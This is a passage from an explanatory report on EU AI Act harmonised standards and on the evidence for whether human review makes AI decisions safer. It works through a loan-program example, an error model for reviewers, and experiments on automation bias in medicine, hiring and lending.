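The timeframe largely determines which category is good enough. Suppose an applicant will lose a house purchase ten days after a wrongful refusal. If an auditor reviews refusals at the end of each 30-day month, about two thirds wait longer than ten days, so the review usually comes too late. If an alert gives a loan officer two days to read the accounts, eight days remain. Continuous monitoring would add little for this applicant, though it might be the only useful measure for a machine that can injure someone within a minute. The draft has a separate clause for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and another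 on "overload and conflict", which could cover alerts that arrive faster than officers can handle them.

Part 3 also has a clause on testing for automation bias, which could fill one of the larger gaps in the Act. A provider might give 40 loan officers 100 files each, plant a wrong recommendation in ten of each officer's files, and count how many of those recommendations the officers approve. The provider would use the result in its estimate of residual risk. The result would depend heavily on test conditions, such as whether the officers know they are in a test and whether they have ninety seconds or ten minutes per file.

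The overseer would need four functions, which correspond to the wording of Article 14. In the loan case they could work like this:

- **Disregard:** the officer decides without using the recommendation.
- **Override:** the officer replaces a recommended refusal with an approval.
- **Reverse:** the officer cancels a refusal that the program has already issued.
- **Safe state:** the officer stops the program, and all new applications go to staff.

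Reversal may be the hardest to provide. A bank can withdraw a mortgage refusal, but the applicant still loses the house if the seller has already sold it to someone else.

The draft has clauses on conditions, documentation and "limitations on residual risk" for measures that the provider leaves to the bank. If these clauses restrict how much risk a provider may pass on, they would make it harder for providers to sell a poorly tested program and just tell loan officers to be careful.

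The draft has separate clauses for remote biometric identification, including on technical means of preventing unreviewed identifications and on keeping the reviewers independent of each other. Part 1 covers the reviewers' names, so the two-person rule now depends on two standards. Another clause covers the reviewers' competence, and the Commission may object to it. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, requirements should apply to a product's design and properties, not to a company's competence or resources. Those criteria suit a product such as a pressure valve better than a system that relies on a trained person for part of its safeguard.

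DIN publishes the table of contents free of charge. According to DIN, the draft itself costs at least €105.20.

### How the standards depend on one another

The logging draft contains three normative references, to the standards on quality management, risk management and the technical side of logging. The relevant content of those standards becomes part of the draft's own requirements. If the loan company uses the risk management standard, prEN 18228, and finds that a recession could make its program refuse too many self-employed applicants, Part 1 of EN 18229 requires it to log events that help people analyse such a situation. ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical basis for the logs, and the quality management standard, EN 18286, governs the company's procedures for acting on them. The Act connects these steps in much the same way, and the standards cover each step in a separate document.

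CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228, covers the whole process from identifying hazards to collecting information after the sale, including the hierarchy of risk controls. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. One company could therefore accept a gap in refusals of up to 3 points between two groups while a competitor accepts up to 12, and both might follow the standard if they can support their figures. An annex gives guidance on criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is "informative", meaning that it contains no requirements. Publishing this standard would not settle the dispute between strict and lenient readings of Article 9.

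| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Official since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, out for comment since May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, out for comment since May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, German comment period ended 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Technical side of logging | Final draft since spring 2026 |

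The prefix "prEN" marks a European draft. Only EN 18286 has completed the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026), and the Commission's decision in the Official Journal gave it legal force three months later (Digital Policy Alert, *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) presents it as a route to compliance with Article 17 in particular. So the loan company can now get a presumption of conformity for how it organises its work, but not for its program's accuracy, its logs or the loan officer's ability to overrule the program.

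The delay has several causes. The Commission made its first request before the Act was final and had to amend it afterwards. Its review in February 2025 sent the committee, JTC 21, back to questions of structure and detail. JTC 21 also works by consensus, which takes time when experts disagree about what to measure. It also had to write a new quality management standard after the Commission rejected an international one.

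In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The Act also allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate. The Commission had no plans to do this but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Lawmakers instead chose to postpone the high-risk duties.

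### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

Companies already had two well-known frameworks to choose from. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, and an outside auditor can certify that a company follows it. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the same year, is voluntary and groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

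EU standards bodies prefer to adopt international standards where they can, but the Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. It found that the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to other people. CEN-CENELEC likewise state that the European draft standard on risk management is not for managing risks to organisations themselves.

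Suppose the loan company expects to lose €2 million in discrimination claims and buys insurance against them. It has reduced the risk to its business, but it still refuses the same applicants. A company could pass an audit of its management system with measures like this and still fall far short of what the AI Act requires.

The NIST framework comes closer to the Act on this point because it covers harm to people as well as to organisations. But following it gives no presumption of conformity in Europe, and companies choose which parts to apply. It also lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, so it is about as open on acceptable risk as the European draft. Both frameworks can still save a company work, since a bank that already has clear roles, test records and regular incident reviews does not have to start again for EN 18286.

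### Choosing a measure of accuracy

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that turning the Act's accuracy requirement into a check involves value judgements from the start, even though accuracy looks like the most technical of the requirements. Their example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program that told everyone they were healthy could score about the same.

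Suppose 200 people in a population of 100,000 have melanoma. The table compares that useless program with two real ones.

| Measure | Always "healthy" | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 | 160 | 190 |
| False alarms | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Accuracy (correct answers among all answers) | 99.8% | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| Recall (melanomas found among all melanomas) | 0% | 80% | 95% |
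| Precision (correct alarms among all alarms) | No alarms | 13.8% | 4.5% |
| F1 score (combines precision and recall) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Balanced accuracy (average for ill and healthy people) | 50% | 89.5% | 95.5% |

Plain accuracy ranks the useless program first. The F1 score ranks program A above program B, and balanced accuracy reverses that order, although both are standard measures calculated from the same results. More careful measurement cannot settle which program is better, because the two make different kinds of mistake. If missing one melanoma is as bad as U unnecessary referrals, program A's errors are as bad as 40U + 1,000 unnecessary referrals and program B's are as bad as 10U + 4,000. Program B is therefore better only if U is above 100.

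Somebody has to choose U, or choose a measure with a similar hidden weighting. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that even assuming such a number exists is a moral position, because it means weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of the health service. They also warn that combined scores make the weighting harder for an auditor to find. Reporting recall and precision separately helps, but the provider must then set a minimum for each, which requires the same judgement.

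A test set can match the population by sex and by ethnicity and still include hardly any Black women, leaving the developer with little idea how well the program works for them. The Act requires providers to document which measures they used, why these are appropriate, and how accurate the system is for specific groups. This requirement doesn't specify which reasons an authority should accept.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy to have the same limitation, because European standard-setters usually avoid difficult moral questions and scientists have not agreed on acceptable error rates across so many uses. The standard will probably specify how the provider should select, measure and record its metrics, but leave the provider, and later the authorities, to decide which values are acceptable. The draft on risk management suggests they are right, since it requires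 criteria but does not set the levels.

### Should private committees decide?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against the influence of corporate lobbying, objects to leaving these matters to standard-setters at all. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) criticises lawmakers for letting standards organisations define details on which the Act's protection depends. Parliaments and courts, acting in public, normally settle questions such as how large a gap in refusals between ethnic groups a lender may tolerate.

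The group complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting, and that the public should be able to see who writes harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests.

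The Commission replied that seven of its officials follow the committee's work as non-voting observers and that it reviews every standard before giving it legal force. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and the European Parliament and member states can formally object to a standard after publication. Organisations representing small businesses, consumers, the environment and trade unions take part with EU funding. The consumer organisation ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds. The small business organisation chairs the working group on risk and quality management, while the environmental organisation mostly follows the work. The Commission also thinks it reasonable for industry to play a central role, since standards require technical expertise and companies are their main users.

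The evidence on who dominates JTC 21 is weak on both sides. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. But the Commission has no official statistics on membership, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A headcount also cannot show who drafts the text or has time to attend every meeting, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with industry clients. Publishing the experts' affiliations would help settle the question.

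The Commission opposes releasing drafts and minutes. It argues that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal refers to it, so the public interest that the Court recognised in finished standards does not extend to these documents. It also argues that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. This position is consistent, but under it the public gains a right to see the text only after the committee has made its choices. In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether minutes and lists of participants should be public.

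The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. This is a good reason to admit such experts but a poor reason to keep their employers secret. The Commission's only reply about disclosure was that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

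Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had reviewed the substance of their work. She still urged it to use the means it has to encourage those bodies to be more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her finding concerns how the Commission supervised the process, and leaves open whether lawmakers should have delegated such questions. Opening the committee's meetings would also help only with the choices the committee makes. If the standards leave the acceptable error rate to each provider, each company will decide in private how many melanomas its program may miss.

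## Does human oversight make an AI system safer?

The AI Act requires human oversight on the assumption that it reduces risk. A loan officer who reviews a program's recommendations can approve applicants the program wrongly rejected, but can also overrule the program when it was right. Whether review helps on balance depends partly on how accurate the program is, so the Act's accuracy and oversight requirements affect each other.

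### A simple model of review

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. After review, the remaining errors are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer introduced:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

In this example, a loan officer corrects 60% of the program's errors (d = 0.6) and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct recommendations (f = 0.05). The table shows the results of applying these rates to 1,000 applications under an older and a newer version of the program.

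| | Older program | Newer program |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
| Errors the officer corrects | 60 | 12 |
| Correct recommendations the officer overturns | 45 | 49 |
| Errors after review | 85 (8.5%) | 57 (5.7%) |

The officer is equally skilled in both cases. But the newer program gives the officer only 20 errors to catch and 980 correct recommendations that the officer could wrongly overturn, so review nearly triples the number of errors. Even with this review, the bank does better with the newer program than with the older one. It would do better still if this officer did not review the newer program's recommendations.

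Review leaves the number of errors unchanged when the program's error rate e equals f/(d + f), which is about 7.7% for this officer. The newer program makes 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so review reduces errors only if the officer is more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one. For the older program, the threshold is nine times. This officer is 12 times as likely, so their review reduces errors with the older program but adds them with the newer one.

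When a law requires both high accuracy and human override, overseers have a harder job as systems improve. A bank that buys a better program but keeps its old review procedure could make more errors than the program would alone. The Act allows the bank to avoid this. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system, not to be present. The bank therefore does not need an officer to review every file unless the provider's instructions require it.

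Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants have irregular incomes, and the newer program makes 15 of its 20 errors on this group. If the officer reviews only those 100 files, they correct nine errors and introduce about four. That leaves about 15 errors, compared with 20 without any review and 57 if the officer reviews everything. Targeting the review this way only works if the provider knows where its program is weak and tells the bank.

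### What the model leaves out

The model counts every error equally. With the newer program, the officer corrects 12 errors and introduces 49, so review is still worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than about four times as much harm as each introduced one. This could be true in medicine, where missing a cancer is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. A bank can also account for this difference in harm by letting officers overturn refusals but not approvals. Officers could then approve some bad loans but could not wrongly refuse anyone the program would have accepted.

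Rare disasters also don't show up in average error rates. If a faulty data feed makes the program wrong in 60% of cases for a day, the same officer reduces the error rate to 26%. More importantly, the officer may notice that something is wrong and stop the program. A program with a 2% error rate over a year can still have a few such days, so the power to stop it can be valuable even if reviewing individual files is not.

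Tests on ordinary applicants also reveal little about how well the program withstands attacks by people trying to deceive it. If fraudsters discover a kind of forged payslip that the program always accepts, its error rate on their applications is 100%. An officer who looks at the payslip may spot the forgery, although a good enough one would deceive the officer too.

An applicant may want a person to consider their case even if this doesn't make the decision more accurate. *Better together*, a study of oversight and fairness under the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as part of fairness, alongside equal treatment. This is a good reason to give refused applicants a hearing, but a weaker reason to have an officer check files before the decision, because the applicant never meets the officer and may not know about the check.

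### What experiments have found about overseers

The model treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but both depend on the person, the task and what the person sees on the screen. Researchers have measured how people perform with AI in well over a hundred experiments.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

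The comparison with AI alone matters most for oversight because it isolates what the person adds. Where the AI was better than people, adding a person made the results worse than those of the AI alone (g = −0.54). Where people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). In one experiment, similar participants did two tasks with AI that was 73% accurate on each. They identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with AI. Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

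These figures are partly out of date because the experiments used systems from before mid-2023. As AI improves, it will outperform the overseer on more tasks, and the loss of 0.54 may become the more relevant figure. The experiments are also limited as evidence on oversight because many participants were students or paid online workers, and the researchers measured average performance, which reveals little about rare disasters. The results also varied widely, and the analysis only partly explained why.

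#### Doctors reading scans

An experiment on knee scans allows a direct estimate of *d* and *f*. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each diagnosed 200 patients with a possible torn ligament, once with AI and once without, in random order and at least 14 days apart. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right without AI followed a wrong AI diagnosis. These cases made up 45.5% of all the mistakes that clinicians made with AI.

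Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites that share as evidence of Article 14 failing "in exactly the way the provision anticipates and cannot prevent". The experiment's full results support a more favourable view:

| | When the AI was right (90.9% of readings) | When the AI was wrong (9.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians correct without AI | 88% | 77% |
| Clinicians correct with AI | 99% | 67% |

The right-hand column shows automation bias, as seeing a wrong diagnosis lowered the clinicians' accuracy by ten percentage points. But they still rejected two thirds of the AI's errors, and they changed fewer than 1% of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI alone would have been wrong in 9.1% of readings, while the clinicians using it were wrong in 3.6%. In the model, *d* was about 0.67 and *f* about 0.007, so these clinicians would have improved any system with an error rate above roughly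 1%. The 45.5% is so high mainly because few other mistakes remained.

The clinicians were poor judges of their own bias, though. The researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. A hospital that relied on its staff to report automation bias would probably receive no reports of it.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms much less accurately when they were given wrong suggestions. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from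 82.3% to 45.5%.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain part of this gap. Before the knee test, the researchers showed clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely, and the screen displayed how confident the AI was. The mammogram readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. They also had to choose among several categories of suspicion, whereas the clinicians in the knee test were looking for a torn ligament. In both experiments, the doctors were taking a test and were not responsible for a patient. The results show that *d* can range from about 0.2 to 0.7 among medical professionals, but a hospital cannot use them to predict where its own staff would fall.

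#### Discriminatory recommendations

In the loan case, the main danger is a pattern of unfair refusals. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent such a pattern. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants, adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much of a small loan's proceeds to return to a lender. The researchers used these results to train programs that predicted who would perform well.

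In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed. The researchers randomly assigned them no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told the professionals in the generic group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

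The professionals followed the fair and the generic AI equally often. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. They no longer did so with the fair AI, and they discriminated against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not remove nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices with or without AI.

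The professionals often overrode the AI, so blind obedience was not the cause. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a program's advice, more than automation bias. But the professionals did not override the AI in the cases where it was unfair, so telling a bank's officers to override it more would probably have made little difference.

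The experiment may understate what overseers can do, because it paid overseers for picking good performers and did not reward fairness. The generic programs also predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones, at least on the researchers' data. But real employers and banks pay for performance too. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

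A University of Washington experiment on hiring produced a more extreme result. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, and names and memberships signalled their race. Participants had no AI in the first round, then received neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, which the researchers had written to imitate the bias of real language models. OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*, a software vendor's summary of the study, reports that the 528 participants reproduced the bias almost perfectly.

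The task may have caused the stronger effect. When candidates are equally qualified, participants have no obvious reason to reject any recommendation. A biased choice looks as sensible as a fair one in any single round, so the bias is visible only when someone adds up the choices. Using equally qualified candidates also makes the experiment fairly realistic, because a careful employer would already have removed the obviously bad recommendations.

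#### When people and AI make different mistakes

Adding a person can make an AI system's results more accurate. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises a recent study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written medical cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and AI tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Adding one AI model to a group of people improved the result, and so did adding a person to a group of AI models.

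In such a group, each member gives a diagnosis without reviewing anyone else's, and a rule combines them. A loan officer who sees the program's recommendation before forming a view may lose the independence that makes their judgement useful. The knee experiment is consistent with this, since clinicians recognised 77% of the AI's errors when they could not see its diagnosis and 67% when they could. Yet Cabitza (2023) found that diagnoses were more accurate when the AI went first than when the doctor did. Perhaps the doctors in that study gained more from the AI's correct answers than they lost to its mistakes, as the clinicians with the knee scans did. A provider would have to test both orders on its own task.

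Overseers can also rely on AI too little. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* bases the conclusion in its title on an experiment with radiologists and novices. The warning in Article 14 covers only overreliance. An overseer who responds to it by rejecting more outputs will raise both *d* and *f*, and *f* matters more when the system is accurate.

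### Green's argument and "humanwashing"

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, made the best-known case against oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Drawing on evidence like the mammogram results, he argues that people often cannot oversee algorithms effectively, though governments assume they can. If so, oversight fails to protect the people affected. It also does harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed program on the grounds that an official will check every decision, then blame the official when the program causes harm. Green writes that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026).

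Suppose a welfare agency has an AI system that wrongly cuts off benefits in 20% of cases. Without human review, the agency would have to withdraw it. If a caseworker catches a quarter of the errors and overturns no correct decisions, the rate falls to 15%, and the agency may feel able to use the system. Review has made the system safer, but if the agency's old procedure wrongly cut off benefits in 8% of cases, switching to the reviewed system nearly doubles the number of people who wrongly lose them. Comparing the system with and without review would not show this increase, because without review the agency would have kept the old procedure.

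Wilson and colleagues extend the argument to the way companies and researchers describe AI. They define "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, as using phrases such as "human in the loop" to present a system in the best possible light without disclosing its drawbacks. The phrase comes from engineering, where a person supervising a remote-controlled machine receives information from its sensors and sends instructions back, but in everyday speech someone kept "in the loop" only receives information. A company can use the phrase for a loan officer who sees each recommendation and never changes one, and its customers may think the officer controls the program.

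An organisation can benefit legally from being vague about what a human in the loop does. Some rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation that adds a person to the process may have fewer obligations to the people affected. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking anyone who mentions a human in the loop what effect the human has on decisions, and what evidence there is for it.

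That is a good test, but some claims against oversight go too far. Wilson and colleagues cite Green for the view that no empirical evidence shows improvement from human oversight. But the clinicians in the knee experiment more than halved the AI's errors, as did the participants who classified birds. Wilson and colleagues also suggest that better models may lead to worse outcomes, because Vaccaro and colleagues found losses where AI outperformed people. Those losses are relative to the AI alone, and the people who judged hotel reviews still did far better with AI than without it.

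Green's argument about legitimacy holds despite these objections, because it concerns what agencies do when nobody has shown that review works. But it depends on the political assumption that agencies would reject flawed programs if they could not promise human review. An agency under pressure to cut costs might adopt such a program anyway and drop the caseworker. Abolishing the oversight requirement would then remove a weak safeguard without replacing it.

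### Can better arrangements make review work?

Defenders of oversight can answer that many experiments tested poorly prepared people in poorly designed roles. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives examples of oversight working, including UK child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. But it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

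Training probably helps, but the evidence suggests a general warning is not enough. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and it influenced them anyway. The clinicians who did well with knee scans had seen specific examples of the AI's mistakes. For a loan officer, this would mean studying the files of self-employed applicants whom the program wrongly refused, rather than taking a course on the dangers of automation bias.

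Overseers also need to know when to overrule the system. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for guidance on this and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Formal authority is of little use if officers expect trouble for using it. If the bank counts approved loans that go bad but not wrongful refusals, a sensible officer will let refusals stand, whatever the instructions say.

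A bank can often make time for more careful review by reviewing fewer files. In the 25 hours it takes to spend ninety seconds on each of 1,000 files, an officer could spend ten minutes on each of 150, which might include every applicant with an irregular income. However, speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness. With AI, the clinicians reading knee scans averaged 9.4 seconds per scan, down from 14.0, and were more accurate.

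The screen can also help direct attention. The researchers in the knee experiment identified the range of AI outputs in which a diagnosis was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them, and proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis in that range so that clinicians would decide for themselves. They estimated that this would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%, but they calculated the figure by recombining existing results, so the idea still needs a trial with new cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest going further and giving the AI only the parts of a task that it does clearly better than people. Only three of the experiments they found had tried this, and the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

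#### Testing the overseers

Nobody can be sure that these measures work until someone tests whether the overseers improve decisions. In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) argued that organisations should use human overseers only where evidence shows that the overseers prevent harm in the case at hand. Bauer is more pessimistic, and argues that neither a regulator nor a client can verify whether a person is able to override a system. They can see that the company appointed and trained somebody, but this is a poor guide to whether that person would catch an error.

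A bank can get better evidence than that by planting wrong recommendations among the files of past borrowers, whose repayments it already knows. It must measure both *d* and *f*, because an officer who overturned every recommendation would get a perfect score on a test that counted only the wrong ones caught.

Measuring *f* reliably takes a large sample of files. With the newer program, an officer who corrects 60% of its errors improves decisions only if they spoil fewer than about 1.2% of its correct recommendations. In a sample of 100 correct recommendations, an officer at that limit would spoil one on average and an officer at 5% would spoil five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a sample of 1,000, the expected numbers are 12 and 50, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. A large bank can reach that sample size by pooling the results of many officers, but a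 small one may need the provider to run the test for all its customers.

Such a test is also limited to applicants who looked good enough to receive a loan, because the bank has no repayment record for people it refused. The officers may perform differently on the refused applicants, who most need a second look.

#### Oversight by institutions

An individual officer cannot see some problems. Of the borrowers who had repaid in full, the program described earlier would have refused 15% of the self-employed and 4% of the salaried. An officer who handles 20 creditworthy self-employed applicants and 80 salaried ones would see about three wrongful refusals in each group, so nothing would look wrong. Across 10,000 such files, the bank would see about 300 refusals among 2,000 self-employed applicants and 320 among 8,000 salaried ones. Someone at the bank other than the person approving files has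 to make that comparison.

The Joint Research Centre drew a similar conclusion from its experiment. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends moving from oversight by individuals to an integrated system that combines fairer programs, training, clear guidelines on overriding the AI, and continuous monitoring of results. Gaudeul and colleagues add that organisations should also review the overrides, since people can use them to reintroduce their own preferences.

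Green likewise proposed moving to institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human review it plans will work. The public could then review the agency's case. This answers the objection about legitimacy, because the agency could no longer adopt a bad program by promising an untested safeguard.

However, institutions have their own interests. A bank that profits from a biased program has little reason to look for the bias, and the professionals in the interviews already put their employer's interests first. An institutional review also comes too late for an applicant who needs a decision this week. Institutional review therefore works best alongside a person who can correct individual cases.

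### How the law separates real review from nominal review

Courts and regulators have to decide when a person's involvement is real enough to count. The leading EU case is *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, because it regarded the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision about the applicant, since the bank decided who got a loan.

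Article 22 of the GDPR generally protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. The Court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection, because otherwise the bank would be the only decision-maker but would lack the information held by the agency.

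The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off a score, because the test is how much the score determines the outcome in practice. EU data protection authorities had taken a similar position in 2018 guidelines, which require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In an earlier case on airline passenger data (C-817/19), the Court also required clear rules to guide the officials who check automated matches. Checks had shown that at least five in six of the people flagged were false matches, so even a mediocre reviewer would correct many errors.

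The Court did not say how often a bank must depart from a score to avoid drawing strongly on it. Counting overrides is a misleading way to judge this. With the newer loan program, a perfect reviewer would overturn 20 of 1,000 recommendations, and an officer who approves everything would overturn none. The officer in the model would overturn 61 recommendations, 49 of which were correct. That officer would look the most independent despite making the most errors. An authority would learn more from testing officers on cases with known answers, or from reading the reasons they gave in a sample of files.

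*SCHUFA* also concerns whether a person really made the decision, not whether that person made it better. A bank could satisfy the Court with officers who think independently but are often wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer to a safety test because it requires oversight to be effective and to aim at preventing or minimising risks.

The two laws also differ in whether human involvement can change which rules apply. Real human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but in the Commission's view it does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Bauer says the draft applies this only where the person cannot in fact overturn the output, but the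 quoted wording contains no such condition. A provider therefore cannot avoid the requirement for effective oversight by pointing to the oversight it already has.

The European Commission published these draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. It extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The Commission states in the draft that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

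Data Protection Report and the law firm Freshfields both note that the kind of human involvement can still matter under Article 6(3). This provision exempts systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already completed. A tool that corrects the grammar in a loan officer's finished report could qualify. The loan program itself is not exempt because it profiles applicants by estimating their likelihood of default from their income, debts and payment history, and the Act always treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk.

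## When does transparency help safety and oversight, and when does it harm them?

Whether transparency makes an AI system safer depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it. A loan officer needs some information about how a program works and where it fails to question its recommendation, and the AI Act requires providers to supply that information. But disclosure can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing, show fraudsters which forgeries will pass, reveal trade secrets or expose customers' finances.

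### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An officer who reads "refused because of irregular income" can check the accounts and may find a seasonal business that earns well every summer. Good explanations should therefore raise *d* (the share of errors that officers correct) and lower *f* (the share of correct recommendations they overturn). In recent experiments, explanations have usually lowered *f* but rarely raised *d*.

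In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that 75% of the advice was correct. Half the participants also saw a written explanation of the advice.

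| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The increase in the first row is statistically significant, while the small drop in the second could be due to chance. Explanations improved decisions by about three percentage points overall, because participants agreed more often with advice that was usually right. Participants did not get better at spotting bad advice. Even the most successful group got only 66.9% of prices right, and would have reached 75% by accepting all the advice.

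The experiment also tested a more detailed display, which split the advice into one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the car's specifications. With this display, participants overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, down from 41.9%. They followed the advice more when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had arranged the listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. A bank that shows its officers separate verdicts on income and payment history might get the same result.

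*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations and source links. The researchers gave 308 US adults difficult yes-or-no questions, along with answers from a fictional AI model called Theta.

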